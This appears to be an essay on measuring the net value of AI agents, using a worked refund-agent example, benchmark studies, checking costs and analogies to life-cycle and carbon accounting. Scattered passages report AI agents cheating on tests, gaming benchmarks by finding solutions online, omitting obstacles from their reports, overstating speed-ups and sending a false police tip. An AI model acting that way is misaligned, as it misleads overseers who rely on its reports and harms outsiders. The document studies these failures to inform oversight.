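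In one of the largest studies outside software, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces about AI chatbots. Salvaggio (2025) reports in *Generative AI's Productivity Myth* that up to 90% of users thought the tools saved them time, but the average saving was only 2.8% of working hours, about an hour in a 37-hour week. Chatbots also created new tasks for 8.4% of workers and had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation.

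The new tasks matter for the boundary because they can fall on someone other than the person who saves time. A teacher who now has to work out whether pupils wrote their own essays has a new task, even if the teacher never uses a chatbot. A survey that asked only users about their savings would miss this work. The 8.4% is a share of people, so it can't be subtracted from a share of hours. If each affected worker spent an hour a week on the new tasks, that would average five minutes a week across the workforce. The savings come from chatbots rather than agents, and the figures are too old to use as an estimate for current tools.

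### Costs that arrive months later

Some of the work falls on the same team later. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the code editor used in METR's first trial. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers identified adopters by the settings files that Cursor users save with their code, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that never adopted it.

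In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have and made 55% more commits. The gain in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that He and colleagues found no significant gain in speed. But warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% on average, a standard measure of the code's complexity rose by 42%, and both stayed high for the six months that the researchers followed.

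The added complexity may explain only part of the lost speed. He et al. found that rising complexity and warnings reduced the amount of code added later, but they estimate that complexity would have to rise about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the whole gain. They think it likely that many developers also grew frustrated and stopped using Cursor. In that case, the people left to deal with the extra complexity no longer had the tool's help.

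Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code, and human programmers adding code at the same pace might have caused a similar rise. After allowing for the size of the code, the researchers attributed a 9% rise in complexity to Cursor. The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors. Current agents write better code and can do some of the repairs themselves. Complexity is also only a warning sign of later costs. To measure those costs, a company would have to time how long its staff or agents take to change old code that an agent wrote.

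### Harm to people outside the organisation

In July 2026 a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, and the error came to light about two months later. Fortune reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did the police little harm. But any harm fell on people outside Anthropic, and an August account of the model's work would have recorded none. If a detective had followed up the tip, it could have taken days of police time and put an innocent person under suspicion.

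Economists call a cost that falls on people who had no part in a decision an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of an agent that follows misleading text on a vendor's web page and places a harmful order 40 times before anyone looks. The expected harm is the chance of a failure multiplied by how much is exposed to it, how much authority the agent has, and how far the error spreads before someone stops it, summed over everyone the agent's actions reach. The agent's error differs from a clerk's in how far it spreads. If each order cost an outsider $50, a clerk who noticed after the first would cause $50 of harm, while the agent would cause $2,000. A check after every ten orders would limit the agent's harm to $500.

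It is also hard to say who should pay, because the vendor's page, the search that found it, the model, the agent's permission to order and the long gap between reviews all contributed to the 40 orders. A company can record the harm without settling that question.

When firms share a loss, each has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose 100 firms rely on the same online service, and a failure caused by one firm's agent would cost each of them $1 million. A $500 check lowers the chance of failure by one in 10,000. The check is worth $100 to the firm that pays for it and $10,000 to all the firms together, so no firm acting alone would buy it. This suggests that firms do too little checking and would all be better off if they did more.

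In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) shows why the second half of that conclusion may fail. In Pinter's model, AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. More diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits everyone. If all firms spend more on verification and keep the same AI capacity, useful work expands and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert more and undoes part of the improvement. More verification therefore doesn't necessarily make people better off, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can, because it reduces diversion without sacrificing useful output. The result is theoretical. Pinter took the model's numbers from answers given by leading AI models, and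 the central values of those answers implied little diversion for now.

The supply of good checkers, which Catalini and colleagues expect to shrink, may be a shared resource. In the *Cognitive Debt* (2026) model, everyone benefits from this supply, but each person who lets AI replace their own practice bears only a small part of the cost. A company whose clerks lose their skill at deciding refunds bears most of that cost itself, but it would bear much less if it could hire experienced clerks trained by other companies.

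### Benefits to other people

Analysts who look for costs that fall on other people or arrive later should look equally hard for benefits that do the same. In Xu and colleagues' study, the least experienced contributors gained most, and some of them may later become reviewers. A project that recorded only the 6.5% increase in core developers' reviews would miss this possible benefit. Neither study measured whether the newcomers stayed.

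Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. O'Reilly reports that Anthropic's engineers described 27% of their AI-assisted work this way. Some of it is useful, such as documentation and prototypes that inform a decision, and some was never important enough to do but still takes up reviewers' time. In earlier sections, such tasks were valued at what they are worth to the person or company doing them, since they are often done only because agents reduced the effort involved. That rule can undervalue documentation, which mainly helps later readers, so they should estimate its value.

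Faster service mostly benefits customers. Suppose the refund agent gives people an answer a week sooner, and each of the 1,000 customers would pay 50 cents for that. Together they gain $500 a month. But the 60 callbacks take ten hours of customers' time as well as the company's, and at $20 an hour the customers' time is worth $200. At the society boundary, these two items would raise the agent's net benefit from $4,725 to $5,025. Neither belongs in the company's own figure unless it affects the company's revenue, for example because customers who get quick refunds buy again.

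Vendors may be tempted to count benefits to all of society but only the costs to the user. One proposed safeguard is to list each gain or loss outside the organisation with the people it affects, an estimate or range, and the evidence for it. Gains and losses would have to meet the same standard of evidence. Those without a usable estimate can stay on the list without a price.

### Choosing a time horizon

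The period over which costs and benefits are counted can matter as much as whose are counted. Searchinger estimated that corn ethanol causes more greenhouse gas emissions than petrol over decades but not over two centuries. A one-month study of Cursor would have found a large gain in speed, but a six-month study found that the gain faded and the code stayed more complex.

The first choice is which costs to assign to a period. Suppose 10 of the 60 callbacks caused by January's claims come in January, 35 in February and 15 in March. A company that started using its agent in January and closed its books at the end of that month would record $75 for callbacks instead of $450. By March the monthly total would be right, because late calls about January's and February's claims would make up for the calls that March's claims had yet to cause. Counting by calendar month is therefore misleading mainly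 at the start, when most pilots take place, and while the number of claims is growing. It is safer to follow one month's claims until their consequences have arrived.

The company can stop counting callback costs once the amount still to come falls below its cut-off limit of $236 a month. At the end of January, $375 is still to come, so it should keep counting. At the end of February only $112.50 remains, so it can stop and add an estimate for the rest. To predict when the calls will arrive, it can look at how long customers took to dispute the clerks' decisions in earlier years, though customers may take longer to notice the agent's mistakes.

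Some effects appear too slowly for a study to wait for them. Software may stay in use for ten years, but even a two-year study would describe an agent that nobody uses any more. The company can instead report a result at the end of the pilot, state the period it covers, and check the same work again after six months and a year to see how much it cost to maintain. Finding harm that nobody has noticed takes a deliberate search as well as time. The false police tip came to light two months later, so a company whose agent can contact outsiders should review a sample of the agent's messages before recording their cost as zero.

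## Measuring reliability with and without human checking

The refund agent decides 800 of the month's 1,000 claims correctly, so on its own it is 80% reliable. Clerks then check every decision and correct 170 mistakes, bringing the number of correct decisions to 970. The agent and its checkers together are 97% reliable, which is the reliability customers experience. The company needs the 80% figure to work out how many corrections to staff for and what would happen if it stopped checking.

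A vendor could mix the two by advertising 97% accuracy at $0.50 a claim, or about $0.52 per correct decision, but nobody can buy that combination. The agent alone costs $0.50 a claim and $0.625 per correct decision. With human checking and correction, the cost is $6.80 a claim and $7.01 per correct decision, before supervision and set-up. One proposed convention is to print, next to any reliability figure, the cost of the people and machines that produced it.

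The combined figure depends on the agent's error rate $e$ and on the share of errors that checkers catch, $k$:

$$R = 1 - e(1-k)$$

With checking, the service gets 97% of claims right (1 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.97). An agent that made errors on 3% of claims and had no checkers would also score 97%, for $0.50 a claim, so a buyer who sees only the combined figure can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from the agent and how much from the clerks who check it. Clerks working by hand get 98% right, so the agent's service is slightly worse than the old one even with every decision checked.

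### Passing the tests and passing review

Software projects are useful for seeing how much reliability depends on the accounting boundary, because they use both automated tests and human reviewers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes tests the agent has not seen.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each fix into the project or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

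METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. An agent with a 34% acceptance rate therefore scores 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average about 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 35 points without it, and maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests.

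The adjusted figure is better for comparing agents with people, since the same strict reviewers judge both. A project planning its reviewers' time needs the unadjusted figure, because reviewers who send back a third of good human work will probably do the same with the agent's good work, and someone has to deal with each return. The baseline then has to include the time people spend on returned human work.

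METR lists most of the study's limits itself. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as human developers usually can. The maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human fixes. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24 points apply to agents more than a year old. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than the automated score, but this evidence disappeared when it kept only the models that had led the field on release.

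Automated tests can also be too strict. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review by engineers of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. About 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16% of the full benchmark, had flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training, which raises their scores.

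METR found less of this strictness than OpenAI did. Maintainers in its study looked at failed fixes for 27 problems and would have merged a fix for only one of them. OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model struggled with, so its sample probably included many flawed ones.

### How much repair rejected work needs

A rejection rate doesn't measure how far the work is from being usable. METR's earlier *Research Update*, published in August 2025, examined this directly. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from the first developer trial and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its attempts and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation.

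The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make each attempt mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent that never produced a mergeable attempt could therefore still have saved time, provided that instructing it and reading its output took less than about 36 minutes a task.

If a developer had thrown away each rejected attempt and started again, the agent would have saved nothing. The refund example assumes that clerks start again, which is reasonable for a decision to pay or refuse but would exaggerate the work needed to correct code or a long report. The repair times are rough, since METR's staff estimated them by comparing the agent's work with the finished human version. Developers in the trial were slower when they could use similar models, so instructing the agent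 and reading its work may well have used up the 36 minutes.

### Stricter standards and newer models

The closest thing to a repeat of the maintainer study with 2026 models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading rules, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some rules are "blockers", which prohibit faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change. A solution that breaks a blocker scores zero, and other solutions earn points for quality.

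One task asks the agent to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did so for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The screen output was the same, so a test that checked only the output would have passed the solution. But later changes to the function would affect only the first line, so the rules blocked the solution.

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), at 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. On an earlier version with smaller tasks and fewer blockers, they had scored 54.6% and 53.3%. Kimi K3 dropped much further, from 44.2% on the earlier version to 17.7%. A buyer who compared the models on the easier version would underestimate the gaps between them.

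These scores don't translate directly into acceptance rates. A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for quality, so the share of mergeable solutions is at least as high as the score. Language models apply some of the rules, and no maintainer reviews each new solution. The benchmark also has no equivalent of METR's 68%, so the 45.5% shouldn't be compared with METR's adjusted figures. Cognition has a commercial interest in a benchmark that makes coding look unsolved, although Devin is held to the same standard.

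The Remote Labor Index applies a similar test outside software. It consists of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A project counts only if human evaluators rate the agent's result at least as good as a paid professional's work. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best score of 15.8% by mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

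Because the index judges whole projects, it is easier to convert to a dollar value than a score for partial progress. Suppose a client gives every project to the agent and pays a professional whenever the agent fails. With an average project value of $600 and a success rate of 41.3%, the client saves an average of $248 per project, before subtracting the agent's fee and the cost of writing the brief and judging the result. This assumes that the agent succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, which may not be true. The client also has no professional version for comparison, and so may accept work that the evaluators would have rejected.

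### What a round of feedback adds

Some scores already include a person's help. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, gave three agents 322 small fixed-price jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, where the researchers work. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and graded the results. An agent that failed could try again with the grader's comments.

| Agent | Jobs completed at first attempt | After one round of feedback |
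|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

Anyone who quotes the right-hand column should count the graders' time. The published rates imply that the Claude agent retried about 49 of every 100 jobs and completed 11 or 12 of them, so each extra finished job took more than four further reviews. Yi and colleagues also note that they gave no agent a second attempt without comments. Some of the improvement may come from trying twice, which would cost almost nothing.

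They propose a formula for deciding when the help is worth paying for. If one method costs $c_H$ and succeeds with probability $s_H$, and a cheaper one costs $c_L$ and succeeds with probability $s_L$, the dearer method pays when success is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{c_H - c_L}{s_H - s_L}$$

For the refund agent, checking and correction add $6.30 to the cost of each claim and raise reliability from 80% to 97%. That is about $37 per additional correct decision ($6.30 / 0.17). Checking is worthwhile if a right decision is worth at least that much more than a wrong one, and here the difference is $100.

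### Work that passes the check and is wrong

A *shipped defect* is incorrect work that someone accepted. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write it as $d = a(1-y)$ in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, where $a$ is 1 if the person accepts the work and $y$ is 1 if it is correct. The refund company ships 30 defects a month, which is 3% of all claims but 3.6% of the 830 decisions that pass the check, so a defect rate should be reported with its denominator.

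Counting accepted work as correct would hide any defects in it, and in software there can be many. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 changes in which coding agents tried to make programs faster, and re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered less, and nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover.

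The counts overlap, so between 4 and 16 of the 30 fixes did what they claimed and changed nothing else. The sample is small, and all 30 fixes also changed a test, which most such fixes don't. The agent's record in the project was the best predictor of a merge. Acceptance rose from between 31% and 37% to 70% as that record improved. Including a test made no detectable difference. One agent submitted a fix with a claimed 85-fold speed-up, and a maintainer merged it 1.1 hours later. Nobody reported measuring the speed-up again.

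### The agent's own account

A company that saves on checking by asking the agent whether it succeeded may get a wrong answer. Qi and colleagues also re-ran rejected changes whose descriptions reported a measured improvement, and only 6 of the 23 that would run achieved the reported improvement. Their test was rough, with three runs each on workloads that an agent had mostly built, so the true share could be much higher. Even an honest agent can report a wrong measurement, because timing a program reliably takes many repetitions.

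Agents also cheat in some tests. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates on ordinary office work may be quite different, but with a spread this wide, a company can't assume its own agent is honest because another company's is.

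Omissions are harder to spot. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's Codex agent substantially reduced the problem. If the refund agent can't open an order record, decides the claim anyway and doesn't mention it, a clerk who reads only its explanation has no reason to look further.

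Such failures raise the measured success rate if the measurement relies on the agent's own reports, and they lower the share of errors that checkers catch. Suppose 41 of the refund agent's 200 mistakes come with a false explanation, and clerks catch half of those instead of 85%. About 14 more errors would get through each month, costing the company about $1,220. The clerks should therefore compare each decision with the order database and the bank record.

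Benchmarks need similar protection. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run on that benchmark scores zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution. METR excluded such runs from its 2025 study after several agents found the human fix on GitHub.

A model's judgment of other people's conversations has some of the same weakness. When Anthropic lowered its productivity estimate to account for failed tasks, it got the success rates by asking Claude about transcripts, which don't include faults that users discover later. In the same data, success rates fell as tasks grew longer, so an average rate overstates the agent's success on long tasks and understates it on short ones.

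### When a check pays for itself

Checking a claim costs the company $c$. With probability $e$ the decision is wrong, and with probability $k$ the clerk notices. The company then avoids the loss $L$ from a wrong decision but pays $r$ to redo the claim. So a check pays when

$$e \times k \times (L - r) > c$$

For the refund agent, a five-minute check costs $3.75, $k$ is 0.85, $L$ is $100 and $r$ is $15. Checking saves money only if the error rate exceeds 3.75 / (0.85 × 85), or about 5.2%. The agent's error rate is 20%, so each check costs $3.75 and saves $14.45 on average.

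The table gives the monthly net benefit at two error rates, with set-up, supervision and callbacks held constant.

| Claims checked | 200 errors per 1,000 | 20 errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$5,975 | $12,025 |
| A random 20% | −$3,835 | $11,564 |
| All | $4,725 | $9,720 |

At the higher error rate, checking a fifth of the claims still leaves a net loss of $3,835. Each randomly chosen check adds $10.70 to the net benefit, so the company has to check about 56% of claims to break even and all of them to get the largest benefit. At the lower rate, each check loses $2.31, and checking every claim leaves the company $2,305 a month worse off than checking none. A company that keeps its old checking routine after its agent improves greatly can therefore lose a fifth of the benefit.

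Checking only the claims most likely to contain errors can give a higher net benefit than checking all of them or none. Suppose 400 of the claims, perhaps those with missing receipts, contain 180 of the 200 errors. The other 600 then have an error rate of 3.3%, which is below the threshold. Checking only the 400 gives a net benefit of $5,530, which is $805 more than checking everything.

The rule so far assumes that clerks never reject a correct decision. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of work that their own projects had accepted, so wrong rejections can be common where the standard is partly a matter of taste. If clerks wrongly rejected 5% of the agent's good decisions and redid them at $15 each, the threshold would rise from 5.2% to about 6.2%. If they wrongly rejected 32%, the rate in METR's data, it would be 11%.

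A random sample is still worth paying for, because the company can't apply the rule without knowing the error rate. The 20% sample costs $461 a month at the lower error rate, but it may not show whether the true rate is below the threshold. Four errors in 200 checks are consistent with a true rate from about 0.8% to 5.0%, and if the clerks miss 15% of errors, the upper end rises to 5.9%, which is above the threshold. For a better estimate, the company could have a second clerk recheck the sample or combine several months of results.

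The clerks also have to want to apply the rule. Xu, Liu and colleagues prove that an employee will do the right amount of checking if the chance of an audit times the fine for approving a defect equals the damage the defect causes. If the refund company audited one approval in ten, the fine for a $100 mistake would have to be $1,000, which is more than a clerk costs the company for 22 hours. No sensible employer would impose that fine, and the proof assumes that workers don't mind risk. But a clerk who bears none of the $100 loss has little reason to spend five minutes preventing it, so companies can't take the 85% for granted.

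### Rare errors and large losses

In the 20-error case, no checking is the cheaper option because each mistake costs only $100. Suppose that, besides the ordinary errors, one claim in 10,000 is a forged bulk return on which the agent pays out $50,000. That adds $5 to the expected loss on every claim. If clerks catch 85% of the forgeries, full checking costs about $1,945 a month less than no checking, whereas without the forgeries it costs $2,305 more. An average loss per error can therefore mislead unless it includes the worst errors. GDPval's graders also found a few catastrophic failures among many mild ones.

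I doubt clerks would catch 85% of errors. Citing earlier research, Naito (2026) writes in *Flow-by-Flow* that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them.

| Forgeries that clerks catch | Full checking compared with none |
|---|---|
| 85% | +$1,945 |
| 46% | $0 |
| 30% | −$805 |

The company can't learn its position in this table by waiting. At 1,000 claims a month, it should expect one forgery every ten months, and a three-month pilot has a 74% chance of containing none. The pilot's results would then show the higher net benefit and favor ending the checks. One proposed remedy is planting known errors among the claims and counting how many the clerks find. Twenty a month would cost $75 in checking time. But planting errors makes them more common, which may keep the clerks more alert than usual.

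Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as volume grows. Naito treats review as limited by time, so the number of items multiplied by the minutes each needs can't exceed the minutes reviewers have. Past that limit, reviewers skip items or hurry. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who get fewer hours per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average.

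If the refund company doubles its claims to 2,000 and keeps the same checking hours, each check takes two and a half minutes and the clerks catch 60% of errors. They catch 240 errors instead of 170, which might make the checking seem more thorough, but they also miss 160 instead of 30. Naito's model is not based on measured values, but it shows why a count of caught errors is a poor sign of safety.

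For losses of this kind, limiting what the agent may do is often cheaper than checking everything it does. If ten claims a month exceed $1,000 and the company reserves those for clerks, the extra work costs $150. A clerk might also approve the forgery, but the company ran that risk before it had an agent, and no single decision on the remaining 990 claims can pay out more than $1,000.

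## Reporting the result so that it can be compared and checked

The refund company now has an amount for every cost and benefit on its list. The table adds them one at a time to the saving the company first calculated.

| Item added | Change a month | Saving so far | Share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks' wages less the agent's running cost | $15,000 − $500 | $14,500 | 97% |
| Verification | −$3,750 | $10,750 | 72% |
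| Correction | −$2,550 | $8,200 | 55% |
| Supervision | −$900 | $7,300 | 49% |
| Set-up | −$1,500 | $5,800 | 39% |
| Callbacks | −$450 | $5,350 | 36% |
| Residual errors | −$3,000 | $2,350 | 16% |
| The clerks' own spot-checks and errors | +$2,375 | $4,725 | 27% |

The agent saves $4,725 a month, about a third of what the company first expected. An analyst who stopped one row earlier would report $2,350, about half as much, because that figure includes the cost of the agent's mistakes but not the clerks'.

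A cost per unit is easier to compare with other companies' results. Excluding the losses from wrong decisions, the agent and the people around it cost $9,650 a month and settle 970 claims correctly, or $9.95 per correct settlement. The clerks cost $15,375 and settle 980 correctly, or $15.69 per correct settlement.

These figures already penalise mistakes, because a wrong decision adds to the cost but not to the number of correct claims. Adding the $3,000 of error losses to the agent's cost would give $13.04 per correct claim and count each mistake twice.

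The agent's cost per correct claim is 37% lower, but the net benefit is only 27% of the baseline. The gap arises mainly because dividing by correct claims treats a wrong decision as a wasted claim, worth $10 or $16, when the company loses $100. Cost per correct unit therefore suits work where a failure wastes only the effort that went into it, such as a draft that nobody uses. For refunds, net benefit is the better main figure to report.

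### How much the result depends on its inputs

A sensitivity analysis varies the inputs of a calculation to see how much the result changes. For the refund agent, a useful version finds the value of each input at which the net benefit falls to zero, while holding the other inputs constant.

| Input | Value used | Net benefit is zero at |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to check a decision | 5 | 11.3 |
| Minutes to decide a claim by hand | 20 | 12.4 |
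| Share of errors that clerks catch | 85% | 57% |
| Agent's wrong decisions per 1,000 claims | 200 | 370 |
| Loss from a wrong decision | $100 | $573 |
| Months over which set-up is spread | 24 | 5.8 |

Errors in several inputs can together turn a net benefit into a loss, even when no single error would. Suppose that checks take 7 minutes, clerks catch 75% of errors, supervision takes twice as long and the set-up lasts 12 months. Any one of these changes alone would leave a monthly net benefit above $3,000, but all four together would produce a monthly loss of $875.

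*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, an October 2026 book by Laurent Goujon of IBM France, contains a worked example. The book's AAM/5C model describes company computer systems in which agents handle alerts and breakdowns. The example starts with gross savings of €1,689,038 a year and deducts supervision, at 20% of the cost avoided, and errors, which leaves €1,249,888. Dividing that by the €450,222 annual cost of running the system gives a ratio of 2.78, above Goujon's target of 2.5.

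The book then makes one group of assumptions pessimistic at a time. The ratio falls to 2.42 with pessimistic assumptions about the price and volume of model usage, to 2.14 for the staff who govern the agents, to 2.08 for the software platform, and to 1.54 for supervision and errors. With all four groups pessimistic, it is 0.86, so the system costs more than it saves. By the book's formula, a change as small as supervision taking about 27% of the avoided cost instead of 20% would make the ratio miss its target.

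Goujon assumed all of these inputs, so the analysis identifies supervision and errors as what to measure first but isn't evidence of their size.

The sensitivity analysis also keeps the largest input, gross savings, the same in every scenario. Almost a third of those savings come from assuming that agents can handle 20% of major incidents by themselves. If agents could handle none, the ratio would be about 1.9. The model also excludes the cost of building the system. A sensitivity analysis tests only the inputs someone chose to vary, so even a careful one can miss the main weakness of a calculation.

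Goujon separates efficiency from cash, which few business cases do. The system pays for itself in cash only if the company turns at least 36% of the net savings into lower spending. Below that, staff have more free time but the company spends more than it saves.

### What ISO requires before a public comparison

Life-cycle assessment has stricter rules for a comparative assertion, a claim that one product is better than or equal to a competing product. ISO 14044, which the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality reproduces as another draft national standard, sets several conditions for a study that supports such a claim in public.

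The two products being compared must perform the same function, measured in the same functional unit. Assessors must use equivalent boundaries, data quality and allocation rules for both, and report any differences. They must also state what they left out, why, and what the omissions imply. When data are missing, the standard allows an estimate from similar technology or an explained value, which can be zero. Most published comparisons of agents count supervision hours as zero without explanation, which doesn't meet the standard.

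The assessors must then analyse sensitivity and uncertainty, and may not use weights to merge different kinds of harm into one score. Finally, a panel of at least three people, chaired by an independent expert, reviews the study. The panel can include representatives of competitors and affected industries. For the refund agent, a sensible panel would include someone from customer service, who would ask about the callbacks.

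These rules have gaps. The company that commissions a study also chooses the chair of the review panel. The strictest duties apply only to studies intended for public comparison, so a company can avoid them by publishing separate studies of two products and letting readers compare them. The standard entitles anyone who receives the results to a supporting report, with confidential details left out if necessary, but some companies treat the whole report as confidential. Even with these gaps, the rules require more disclosure and review than a vendor's case study of an agent usually provides.

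### Competing rules for the same window

Two life-cycle assessments can both follow ISO 14044 and still make different choices. Product category rules limit these choices by fixing the unit, the stages and the assumptions for one type of product, such as windows. Manufacturers follow the rules to produce environmental product declarations, which are verified summaries of a product's life-cycle assessment. Organisations called programme operators publish both the rules and the declarations, and Europe has at least 18 of them.

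The operators' rules differ. If a manufacturer cannot document how long a window lasts, the German operator's rules assume 50 years, while the European standards committee's allow up to 30. A 25-year comparison therefore counts half of the burden of making the window under the German rules and five-sixths under the European ones. The operators also differ on the trucking distance to the building site and on whether to count washing the window three times a year.

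For one triple-glazed window, the German rules gave total climate emissions 43% lower than a calculation that assumed a 25-year life. The materials and factory were the same, and most of the difference came from the assumed lifetime. Both results could appear in valid declarations, so a manufacturer can lower its published emissions by choosing where to publish.

Category rules for agents would have the same weakness. Spreading the refund agent's set-up cost over six months instead of 24 cuts the net benefit from $4,725 to $225, so two bodies with different default lifetimes could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent. A shared rule for "customer claims" would be useful only if a single body maintained it, or if each result also included the net benefit under the competing rule.

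### Two figures for the same electricity

Corporate carbon accounting instead kept both of its competing methods. GHG Protocol's 2015 guidance, which thousands of companies use, requires two figures for emissions from purchased electricity (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026). The location-based figure uses the local grid's average emissions, and the market-based figure reflects the company's contracts, for example with a wind farm.

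Location-based and market-based emissions figures can differ widely for the same electricity use. In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the emissions from running one of Google's AI chips, the TPU v5e, for six years. The chip uses about 8,500 kilowatt-hours in that time, which produces 3,104 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent by the location-based method and 1,154 kg by the market-based method. Making and disposing of the hardware adds 402 kg, which is 11% of the location-based total and 26% of the market-based total. An engineer comparing two chips needs the location-based figure, because the market-based figure also changes when the company signs a new electricity contract.

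The market-based method is now in dispute. It lets a company match clean electricity purchases to its consumption over a whole year, so surplus solar power bought in June can be counted against electricity used on a December night. GHG Protocol proposed that large companies match hour by hour, with power that could plausibly reach them. The proposal received nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. According to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Opponents feared that hourly matching would discourage companies from buying clean energy and be hard to administer.

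Opponents and supporters want the figure for different purposes. Many opponents argue that it records what a company buys and needs no physical link to what the company uses. Many supporters want it to direct money to new clean power stations. In July 2026 GHG Protocol's standards board asked for more work on several market-based approaches that reflect these different aims. Having several approaches may serve each aim better, but companies that pick different ones will be harder to compare. Trellis reports that the organisation is also reconsidering a consequential figure, which would credit companies for investments on fossil-heavy grids even where they have no operations.

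### Two boundaries for one Gemini prompt

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Google also reports, on two boundaries, the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini app in May 2025. The prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, counting the AI chips, the computers that host them, machines kept idle for busy periods, and cooling and other overheads. On the narrower boundary common in earlier research, it used 0.10 watt-hours.

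The chips account for 58% of the broad figure, or about 0.14 watt-hours. That is already more than the narrow figure of 0.10, so the narrow method must also give a lower estimate for the chips themselves. Elsworth and colleagues note that energy per calculation depends on how busy the chips are, which can differ between a test and a live service. They also cite two measurements of another model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, that differ sixfold. A published figure therefore needs to come with its measurement method as well as its accounting boundary.

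Even the broad figure leaves out training, external networks and users' devices. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, praises its detail but objects that the emissions figure of 0.03 grams per prompt is only market-based. At Google's location-based rate for 2023, 0.24 watt-hours would produce about 0.09 grams. Mytton also wanted percentiles, because a median doesn't reflect the few prompts that use far more energy.

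The date of a measurement matters as much as its boundary. Energy for the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year, so the 0.24 watt-hour figure would have been about 8 watt-hours a year earlier by the same method. The 0.24 figure is now 18 months old.

### Proposed conventions for agents

No standards body has adopted the conventions below. They are proposals, and each has a weakness.

1. Name the decision that the figure is for. A company deciding whether to buy the refund agent should include its set-up, for a net benefit of $4,725. A company that has already spent the $36,000 and is deciding whether to continue should leave it out, for a net benefit of $6,225. Readers will reuse a figure for other decisions anyway, but they will at least be able to see the mismatch.

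2. Use accepted output as the unit, and publish the standard for accepting it. Buyers pay for work they can use, not for attempts or hours of activity. The objection is that a lenient checker accepts more and so makes the agent look cheaper. A second person should recheck a random sample.

3. Give both sides the same boundary. Otherwise a company can compare a fully loaded salary with a subscription fee. Many companies have no record of their own staff's mistakes, and collecting one may worry the staff. An honest range is better than assuming that people make none.

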